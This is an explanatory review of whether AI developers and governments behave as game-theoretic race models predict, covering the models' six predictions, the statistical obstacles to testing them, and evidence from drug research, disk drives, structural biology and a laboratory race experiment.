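# Do AI developers and states behave as race models predict? The evidence

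## What do race models predict, and what would count against them?

Companies and governments often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals choose how fast and how safely to develop a technology, and the first to develop it gains the most. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Philosophers, economists and political scientists build these models to explain how developers who all fear a disaster can still hurry towards one. The models also imply that appeals to caution will achieve little unless something binds every rival at once.

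Talk of racing is easy to find. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange. Such remarks fit a race model, but people can make them without acting on them. The actions of developers and states are better evidence, provided we know which actions the models rule out.

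### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short Oxford University report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the basis for much of the later work. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. With probability s its AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

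A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, while a disaster gives every team 0. Here e is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe win is for a team, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as disaster.

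Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking therefore gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Staying behind is at least as good when s is no larger than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, or takes complete precautions if Δ is at least e.

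With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the runner-up halves the gap, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If instead the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know less. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. The weakest teams therefore take the most risk. When teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose μ/(en), also capped at 1. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.4, the average chance of disaster is 60% when no team knows any capabilities, 82% when each knows only its own, and 73% when all capabilities are public. With five teams and public capabilities,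 it rises to 87%.

### Prize and perceived risk

The Oxford model has no separate term for the value of coming first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes one. In its model, two countries each choose whether to keep to a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. The prize is A − B, which is how much more a developer or state believes it would get by arriving first than if a rival did. Countries that choose the same pace have even chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting a cost c that both countries bear if either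 accelerates.

When the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. When c exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. Mutual acceleration is stable because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost anyway, so it may as well accelerate too. With a prize of 10 and an x of 0.3, the change from one game to the other occurs at c = 2.

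The cost c includes perceived risk, the probability of disaster that a player itself attaches to developing faster or less carefully. Players act on this estimate whether or not it is correct. Prize and enmity are closely related. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of winning at 1 and of disaster at 0, so their enmity is the prize as a fraction of everything that a disaster would destroy. It is still useful to distinguish the two in empirical work, because a company can expect enormous profits from being first and not care who its rivals are, while a government can dread a rival's victory even if it expects to earn nothing from its own.

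### Six predictions

The models yield six predictions about conduct, each of which some possible observation would contradict.

1. Developers speed up after a rival's advance. In the Oxford model, a runner-up that closes the gap forces the leader to give up safety for speed. It would count against this if spending, hiring and release dates stayed on their earlier course after an advance that nobody expected. The prediction is firmer for leaders than for laggards. Patent-race models from the 1980s, which Fudenberg and Koh review in *Racing to Ruin*, allow for trailing firms that lose heart, so a laggard that gave up after a leader's breakthrough would embarrass some race models and suit others.

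2. Safety effort falls as the contest tightens. The formula Δ/e ties the leader's precautions directly to its lead. The natural measure is the safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute, staff, money or publications that goes to safety work. A safety share that held steady or rose while the gap between the top developers shrank would be evidence against the prediction.

3. Those behind take more risk than those ahead. This follows from the case in which teams know only their own capability. Leaders that tested less than their pursuers, or released products with thinner safeguards, would contradict it.

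4. Restraint by one is exploited by others. A leader that takes more safety than Δ/e hands the runner-up a race worth winning, and in RAND's prisoner's dilemma a cautious country only improves its rival's odds. The clearest counter-evidence would be rivals that slowed down after one of them had. Rivals that simply carried on as planned are a harder case, since they gain ground without having reacted at all.

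5. A larger prize or more enmity means more risk-taking. Developers that valued arriving first most highly, or that most feared a particular rival's victory, should be the least careful, and it would count against the prediction if they were not. Agreements to share the winnings offer another test. Bova and colleagues show that a pledge to donate part of the prize lowers the enmity that matters for decisions. Suppose each team pledges half, and regards the donation as 40% as bad as disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then works like one of about 0.31, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. A binding pledge that left safety effort unchanged would be hard to square with the model.

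6. Higher perceived risk means less risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues cannot generate this one, because in their model everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is 1 − s. It comes from models with a separate term for danger, such as RAND's c. If the developers that gave the highest odds of catastrophe moved as fast, and spent as little on safety, as those that gave the lowest, the prediction would be in trouble.

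The sixth prediction also works in reverse. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calibrates a model of three competing labs with illustrative numbers. When a rule forces every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs also raise their capability research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster research offsets part of the safety gain. A rise in safety spending is therefore compatible with a faster race.

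All six predictions are about the direction of an effect when other things are equal, which they rarely are. When news reaches every developer at once, it is easy to mistake their responses to it for reactions to a rival.

### Where the models disagree

Some findings would refute one race model and confirm another. The disagreements are sharpest over perceived risk, restraint and the number of competitors.

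*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of players who copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. A race lasts a number of rounds, with a small benefit for the faster player in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe players give up some of their payoff to take precautions, and move at speed 1. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move at a higher speed s, but with some probability they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the benefits from each round, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback. Below 1 − 1/s, unsafe play spreads and everyone is better off for it. Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe play spreads although everyone would be better off playing safe. Above 1 − 1/(3s), safe play spreads. If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones,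 the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

These thresholds change what predictions 5 and 6 mean. A rise in perceived risk from 0.4 to 0.7 would leave unsafe play dominant, because both figures lie between the thresholds. The thresholds do not depend on the size of the prize, because once it is large enough to dominate the race, making it larger has no further effect. A flat response to risk or reward therefore counts against models in which behaviour adjusts smoothly, but not against Han and colleagues' model. They also find that, at a setback probability of 0.6, unsafe play takes over in short races but loses out in long ones, where the steady benefits of each round outweigh a distant prize.

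In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed, while a safety threshold (the state of alignment research, say) advances at a fixed rate g. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology passes the threshold, and more likely the further it goes. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, rising risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, both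 perpetual racing and keeping a safe pace are equilibria.

The theory is hard to test in the middle region. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the middle region runs from 0.5 to 1 and includes the effective hazard of 0.9. A leader gains by slowing down if its rival will also slow down after catching up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down temporarily is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while continuing to race is worth 0.3448. The payoffs and risks are the same in both cases, and only the leader's expectation about its rival differs. A firm may therefore race under such conditions without thinking the danger is small, and evidence that firms hold back would not show that race models are wrong.

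*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also complicates predictions 3 and 4. In its pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm that is behind runs at full speed. This adds no danger, because risk depends only on the most advanced technology. A competitor that advances quickly while the leader pauses may therefore be following the cooperative strategy rather than exploiting the pause. The better test is whether it stops when it catches up, which would show that the leader's restraint had worked.

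The two Fudenberg and Koh papers also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger in every case they compare with complete ignorance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds roughly the opposite, because when firms can hide new models for a time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The results differ partly because players in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how close the contest is before making a single, final choice, while those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* learn whether a rival has cheated while there is still time to respond. Faster detection does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible and firms doubt each other's rationality, moderately better monitoring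 can undo an early stop because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) provides the main result on the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well hope to win. A chief executive who calls the technology potentially ruinous and keeps building it is therefore not a counterexample to prediction 6, since the model allows for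 this behaviour. A better test compares more and less worried developers, or one developer before and after its view of the danger changes.

Gan agrees that more labs make each lab race harder, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. In his calibration, two labs put 11% of compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four reach the 95% ceiling. But if each new lab adds a fixed hazard, these shares can fall as labs enter, even though total risk rises. If existing labs became more cautious after a new competitor arrived, that would therefore contradict Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues but be consistent with a version of Gan's model.

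The same two works show that prediction 4 does not hold in all race models. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer course makes its competitors slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. If one lab in a race among equals holds back a little, its rivals slow down when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs, and speed up when it is less. The multiple is 0 for two labs, so the rival always slows down, and it rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four. So only models with a prisoner's dilemma at their core firmly predict that rivals will exploit a cautious lab.

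### The rival explanation: ordinary product competition

Firms hurry in many markets that nobody calls races. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish a race from other competition by its defined goal. For AGI, that goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Countries also compete over economic growth, but "there is no GDP race", they write. Without such a goal, a firm that comes second can catch up later, and losing is much less frightening.

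*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that ordinary market competition can make firms release AI products too early. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and release it later. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it. A firm that releases first keeps a larger market share afterwards, because it collects data from its users and they find it costly to switch. Neither firm can win a decisive advantage, but this modest one is enough to make both release too early, judged by their own joint profits. Sometimes early release is one of several possible equilibria, and each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

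Product competition therefore explains much of what the six predictions describe. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms release sooner when the first-mover advantage is larger and hold back when the product is very likely to be unsafe. A firm may also wait for its rival to launch first, which lets the rival bear the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. That behavior fits poorly with prediction 1. The formal literature does not cleanly separate racing from product competition either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms race even though there is no finishing line and they earn continuing profits that depend on their relative capability.

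Some conduct points more clearly to a race for a decisive prize. A firm that competes only for customers has reason to hurry its releases, but less reason to spend heavily on systems it does not intend to sell. It should care how much business it loses to a rival, but not about the rival's nationality or values, so a response to enmity beyond what lost profit would explain suggests a race. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe play is common when the end of the race is near and fades when it is far off, so racing developers should become less careful as they come to believe that AGI is close. Firms that are merely selling chatbots have no comparable reason to change course when their forecasts of AGI change.

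## How can a race be told apart from ordinary competition and shared news?

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable AI models, buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same research and raise money from many of the same investors. When chips get cheaper, or a paper shows that a new training method works, all of them have a reason to do more, whatever their rivals do. Economists call such an event a common shock, and it makes developers change their conduct at the same time even if they ignore one another. A researcher who tests for a race by checking whether rivals speed up together will therefore usually conclude that there is one, whether or not there is.

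### Two labs that ignore each other

Suppose two labs, A and B, set their research effort every quarter, and neither responds to the other. Each lab's effort is the sum of a shared factor, such as the supply of chips, and its own noise. The factor and the noise each have a variance of 1. The shared factor changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.8 between one quarter and the next.

A researcher who does not know this tests whether A follows B by regressing A's effort on B's effort in the previous quarter. The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of B's effort. The covariance is 0.8, all of it from the shared factor, and the variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 0.4. A appears to add 0.4 units of effort for every unit that B added a quarter earlier, and the time lag makes this look like cause and effect. But if the researcher swaps the labs, the slope is the same, and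 B appears to follow A just as much.

A longer data series would only make the wrong estimate more precise, but measuring the shared factor helps correct it. If the regression includes the factor's exact current value, the slope falls to 0. If it includes a proxy that is half signal and half error, the slope falls only to about 0.24. Published chip prices and counts of influential papers are proxies of this kind, so a modest reaction that remains after controlling for them is weak evidence of a race.

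The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993, which he called the reflection problem. If A responds to B, then B probably responds to A as well, and the data show only where the two end up. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors would also be unable to tell whether a person moves the reflection or the reflection moves the person. In the example, regressing A's effort on B's effort in the same quarter gives a slope of 0.5. If we remove the shared factor and the labs instead react to each other, each adding about 0.27 units of effort for every unit the other adds, the slope is again 0.5.

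### Further obstacles

Developers often learn of a rival's launch in advance from suppliers, early testers and people who change jobs, and they may bring their own releases forward in response. When a developer does this, comparing its conduct before and after the rival's launch shows little change, because it has already reacted.

Safety effort is mostly invisible from outside. Researchers can count published papers and read safety reports, but they rarely see how many tests a developer ran or which launches it delayed. Competition also gives developers a reason to publish less. As competition intensifies, the share of published work devoted to safety could therefore fall even if the share of actual effort devoted to safety stayed the same.

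There are also few cases. Suppose a new release threatens two of five frontier developers, and those two then cut their safety testing more than the other three. Two developers can be picked from five in ten ways, so chance would produce this result one time in ten. Even this result, the most favourable possible, would not be significant by the usual standard of one in twenty. There are more launches to study, but developers release models so often that some launches will fall close together by chance.

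Public statements are a poor substitute for data on what companies do, because companies use them to influence others. *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure* (Lee, 2010) examines what hard disk drive makers revealed about their technology as a way to influence competitors' responses. An AI executive who blames a rival for a hurried launch may likewise be trying to influence investors or regulators, and may have chosen the date for other reasons.

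Famous cases can suggest a race where there wasn't one, even when the facts are right. In 1977 the drug company Squibb patented captopril, the first of the ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure. At least twelve more in tablet form followed or were on their way, most of them apparently much alike, and critics of the industry saw a wasteful race. The economist Iain Cockburn describes this case in his chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), but reports that he and a colleague found no such race when they examined the full research portfolios of ten companies. A history of AI that covered only its best-known scrambles could mislead in the same way.

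Even a proven reaction may be just ordinary product competition, which in economic theory can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to innovate. Gilbert (2006) reviewed this theory in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concluded that competition generally strengthens the incentive when the inventor gets exclusive rights, and weakens it when others can use the invention too. So a researcher who has found a reaction must still show that it was larger than the threat to sales would explain.

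### Research designs that could work

An event study compares behaviour or prices around a dated event with what was expected otherwise. It needs a release that surprised rivals, a credible forecast of what would have happened without it, and a period free of other important news. Share prices suit the method because they adjust within minutes. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compares companies whose share prices move most closely with growth in AI use with those whose prices follow it least. In the five days around model releases by frontier providers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard influences on share prices. Launches explain only part of the most exposed companies' higher returns, which were an extra 0.60% a week over the whole period and an extra 0.34% a week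 when weeks with frontier releases were excluded.

These figures measure what investors expect. Developers' conduct is harder to study in this way because a company takes months to hire researchers or order computing power, and plenty of other news will arrive in that time.

Difference-in-differences deals with common shocks more directly. It compares the change among developers exposed to a rival's advance with the change among unexposed developers. If the exposed group raises its spending by 30% and the unexposed group by 20%, the estimated reaction is 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if spending in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the advance. An unexposed group is hard to find in AI, because nearly every company that trains large models competes with the others. Teams in the same company whose products the advance does not threaten might serve as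 the unexposed group, although managers may move staff and chips from them to the threatened teams.

Another approach uses an instrument, something that changes one rival's effort and affects the others only through that change. For example, if a fire at lab B's data centre cut B's effort by 2 units and A's effort then fell by 0.5, A's response would be 0.25 units for each unit of B's. Most real candidates meet this condition less well. Export controls that deny chips to one country's labs may leave more chips for labs elsewhere, and researchers who leave one lab often join another.

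Structural estimation starts from a complete model of the industry, including what each firm expects its rivals to do. The researcher fits the model to the data, then removes one motive and calculates how the firms would have behaved without it. The economist Igami did this for makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. He wanted to know why established firms adopted new generations of drives later than entrants did, despite having lower costs and strong reasons to pre-empt the entrants. Cannibalization, meaning the sales a new product takes from a firm's own older ones, explained at least 51% of the delay.

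The results are only as reliable as the model. When the same payoffs support both racing and a safe pace, as in part of Fudenberg and Koh's theory, the firms' choice depends on what each believes about its rival. Data on prices and costs may not reveal those beliefs.

Process tracing follows a single decision through memos, emails and testimony. It suits an industry with few companies, because one message in which an executive moves a launch date and explains why can settle a question that statistics cannot. The researcher needs documents that the decision-makers wrote at the time, both from occasions when they reacted to a rival's advance and from occasions when they did not. Court records are valuable because companies must hand over papers they would rather keep private. But lawyers choose which papers to present, and they favour those that support their client's version of events.

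Laboratory experiments avoid common shocks because the experimenter sets the conditions, but their participants do not run AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is one such experiment.

### Drug research and military budgets

The pharmaceutical industry was long the textbook example of a technology race. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested that reputation with confidential records from ten companies, five American and five European, that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered more than 17 years and showed spending on individual programmes, such as the search for ACE inhibitors. This detail matters because two firms with similar total budgets may be working on different diseases.

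Cockburn compares the simplest kind of race to the Klondike gold rush, where prospectors hurried to the same place and every nugget one of them dug up left fewer for the rest. Drug companies in such a race would raise their spending on a line of research together, and each would get less out of it when its rivals did well. To tell a race from a common shock, the researchers needed to know when new scientific opportunities appeared. Their most successful measure used the 100 most cited life science papers of each year, which they treated as a signal for everyone in the field to start at the same time.

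Neither sign of a gold rush appeared. Rivals' spending on the same kind of programme was only weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for scientific opportunity. Year-to-year changes in spending were not correlated either. The best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before. A company whose rivals produced 10% more important patents per research dollar than average produced about 2% more per dollar itself. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as a spillover, in which companies learn from each other's discoveries.

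A null result of this kind does not rule out a race. Cockburn imagines two evenly matched runners, one of whom starts 20 metres ahead and looks over his shoulder. Whenever the follower speeds up, so does the leader, and a follower who foresees this gives up at once. If rival firms behaved this way, their spending would show hardly any correlation even though they were acting strategically. The study also covers only drug discovery, and competition may work differently in clinical trials.

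The finding about reactions applies only partly to AI. Cockburn notes that drug research offers many prizes, whereas race models assume that one prize outweighs the others. Drug programmes also have smooth budgets over three to five years. If AI developers commit to data centres years in advance, their spending could look just as unresponsive. A race would then be easier to see in decisions they can change quickly, such as release dates and the length of safety tests.

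Rivals learn from a successful AI model that an approach works, and may also learn how to copy it. This spillover makes their own research more productive, which gives them reason to invest more. An outsider could easily think they were investing more because they feared losing.

Statistical tests of military arms races gave mixed results for similar reasons. In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a model in which each country's military spending rises with its rival's. Tests on the United States and the Soviet Union often found that a country's previous budget predicted its spending better than the rival's budget did, while the evidence that the rivals reacted to each other was stronger for India and Pakistan. Researchers had only a few decades of annual figures and had to rely on estimates of Soviet spending. Budgets that grow together can also reflect common trends,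 and national totals can hide a close contest over one type of weapon.

### Disk drives

The evidence for racing is better in the disk drive industry. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, as the economist Jennifer Reinganum's theory predicts. The forum post *Is AI like disk drives* explains the logic. A leader that invents a better drive mostly keeps customers it already has, while a trailing firm with the same invention can take customers from everyone else.

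Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, shortage of finance, and the entry and exit of firms. He also looked at situations where rivalry should matter less, such as when a firm made drives for its own computers or when there were many entrants, and found that the pattern was weaker. This comparison is more persuasive than the main result, because there is no obvious reason why a common shock would have less effect exactly where rivals matter less.

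The leaders' slowness in Lerner's data does not rule out ordinary competition. Igami's results for the same industry suggest that established firms held back largely to protect sales of their existing products. Some of the slowness Lerner found may have the same cause, in which case it would reflect the firms' product lines more than a race. Leaders also do not always fall behind. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, finds that leadership persists in mature generations of the technology.

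Theory allows both patterns. In many older models, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today, so it cannot really be behind. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets knowledge build up over time and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up.

Lerner's test would be fairly easy to repeat for AI, since benchmark scores rank developers much as storage density ranked drive makers. But it would show only whether trailing developers innovate more. Testing whether they also take more risk, as race models predict, would require measuring care as well as speed. The disk drive industry offers little guidance on this because a faulty drive endangered little beyond its owner's files.

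### Speed and quality in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides the closest parallel to the trade-off between speed and safety. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The archive also records when work began and which teams were solving the same protein at the same time. These records allowed Hill and Stein to measure competition, speed and quality separately for some 20,000 structures.

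They estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations a scientist could have expected from it, using facts available beforehand such as the gene and the number of earlier papers. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th, on a base of about 6%. Scientists also finished their work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

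Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have little reason to care about being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with potential in their work.

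The two kinds of scientist did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but as potential rose, quality fell much less steeply in the publicly funded groups. By this difference-in-differences estimate, competition made work on high-potential proteins more than four months faster and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The simple comparison gave a drop of 0.7, so nearly half of the apparent effect of competition could have come from something else. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, since the publicly funded groups may also care a little about publishing first.

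They also used whether a protein is human as an instrument for competition. Human proteins attract more competition than those of other species because they matter for medicine, and they are if anything slightly simpler. The extra competition, 3.3 percentage points, was associated with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. The estimate assumes that work on human proteins differs in quality only because of competition, which nobody can fully verify.

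Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others read that almost certainly no one was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, while the others planned to take 17, but their score on an index of quality checks was only 3.4% lower. They were more willing to give up time than to skip checks altogether. Among more than 8,000 scientists in a wider range of fields, expected competition shortened planned projects in every field and reduced checks in most. However, fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, and the answers describe intentions rather than behavior.

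The study makes it more plausible that AI developers would put less effort into safety as a contest tightens. It also shows that a small advantage from finishing first can produce such an effect. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that contests for scientific priority are far from winner-take-all, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. This fits Choi and colleagues' model, in which a modest advantage is enough to make firms rush. Hurried safety testing would therefore not be enough to show that developers are racing for a decisive prize.

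Haste also does more lasting harm in race models than in structural biology. Later teams solved many of the poor protein structures again and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, at roughly $120,000 per protein. The disaster in race models cannot be repaired and would ruin the developer too. That should make an AI company more careful than a structural biologist, if the company believes the danger is real.

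## Do people behave as predicted in controlled race experiments?

In a laboratory game, researchers can vary the danger and watch how players respond, which nobody can do with AI companies. They can also fix the prize and pair rivals at random. If race models describe competition in general, the players' choices should match some of the six predictions.

### A two-player race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player represented a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned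 2 each. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds under the 60% maximum therefore faced a 20% risk.

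Two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 units under the 10% maximum, but only 27 under the 60% maximum and 7 under the 90% maximum. In the two riskier groups, players were therefore much better off if both always chose Safe. However, a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and in a nine-round race that move carried a risk of only 10% even under the 90% maximum.

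Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses, which were that people would play Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe. They measured these attitudes before the race with a choice between six gambles. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the higher risk could have reduced Unsafe play by about six percentage points at most.

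This result counts against prediction 6, that higher perceived risk means less risk-taking. The thresholds in Han and colleagues' race model do not explain it, because the upper threshold at these speeds is 0.78, so raising the risk from 60% to 90% should have made safe play spread. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their own game, in which players copy successful strategies. In that model, Unsafe play nearly disappears at the highest risk. The model came close to the experimental data only when they assumed that players copy success very weakly and often pick a strategy at random.

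The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour in the first two groups differed from their model's predictions. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others and in line with prediction 6. But its members played months later, and 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in a regression that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allowed for the pairing of players.

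### Reactions to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict Unsafe play. They chose these exploratory analyses after their registered hypotheses had failed, so the patterns they found need confirmation in new data.

Players' strongest tendency was to copy their rivals. In the most detailed regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607) for a player who had played Safe in that round and was roughly level in the race. If such a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, they would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

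The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In a simpler regression, the effect multiplies the odds by 2.4. In the type of model the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, it multiplies them by only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Random pairing removes most shocks shared by both players, but not the reflection problem. A rival's last move was partly a response to the player's earlier moves, so the coefficient does not measure the effect of one move on the next, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

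If the pattern is real, it supports prediction 1, that developers speed up after a rival's advance. It fits less well with prediction 4, that rivals exploit restraint, because a Safe move by one player made a Safe reply more likely. That is closer to Gan's result for two labs, in which one slows down when the other does. But people also copy each other's last move in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, with no finishing line or prize for coming first. The copying may therefore be a general habit of reciprocity and have little to do with racing.

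Prediction 3, that those behind take more risk than those ahead, has weaker support than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead lowers the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, a lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. The effect also loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, and in simpler versions the estimated effect of a lead is slightly more Unsafe play.

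One reason for caution about these estimates is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders in any round include many people who were inclined to play Unsafe from the start. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. There is also a bias in the other direction, because only winners and tied players faced a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe moves without danger.

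### What the game leaves out

The experiment's most important omission is a group that faced less competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Someone developing alone might also have chosen Unsafe more than half the time, because it paid better in every round. Since the prize was the same for everyone, the experiment also does not test prediction 5, about the size of the prize.

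The risk also differed from the disaster in race models, which ruins everyone. In the experiment, a player could avoid all danger by finishing second. Under the 90% maximum, the best strategy in the evolutionary model against an Unsafe rival is to do this by staying half a step behind to the end. An AI company cannot escape a catastrophe by letting a rival cause it, which is why firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model keep racing. The experiment therefore removes one of the main reasons for racing, but also a reason for restraint, because no player could harm anyone else.

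The stakes were small too. Participants received a fixed £2 and could earn at most another £5, and the study took about 20 minutes. Someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing about £2 might still take a much smaller chance of a catastrophe seriously. Participants also decided alone, with no board, investors, safety staff or regulator, and could not talk to their rivals.

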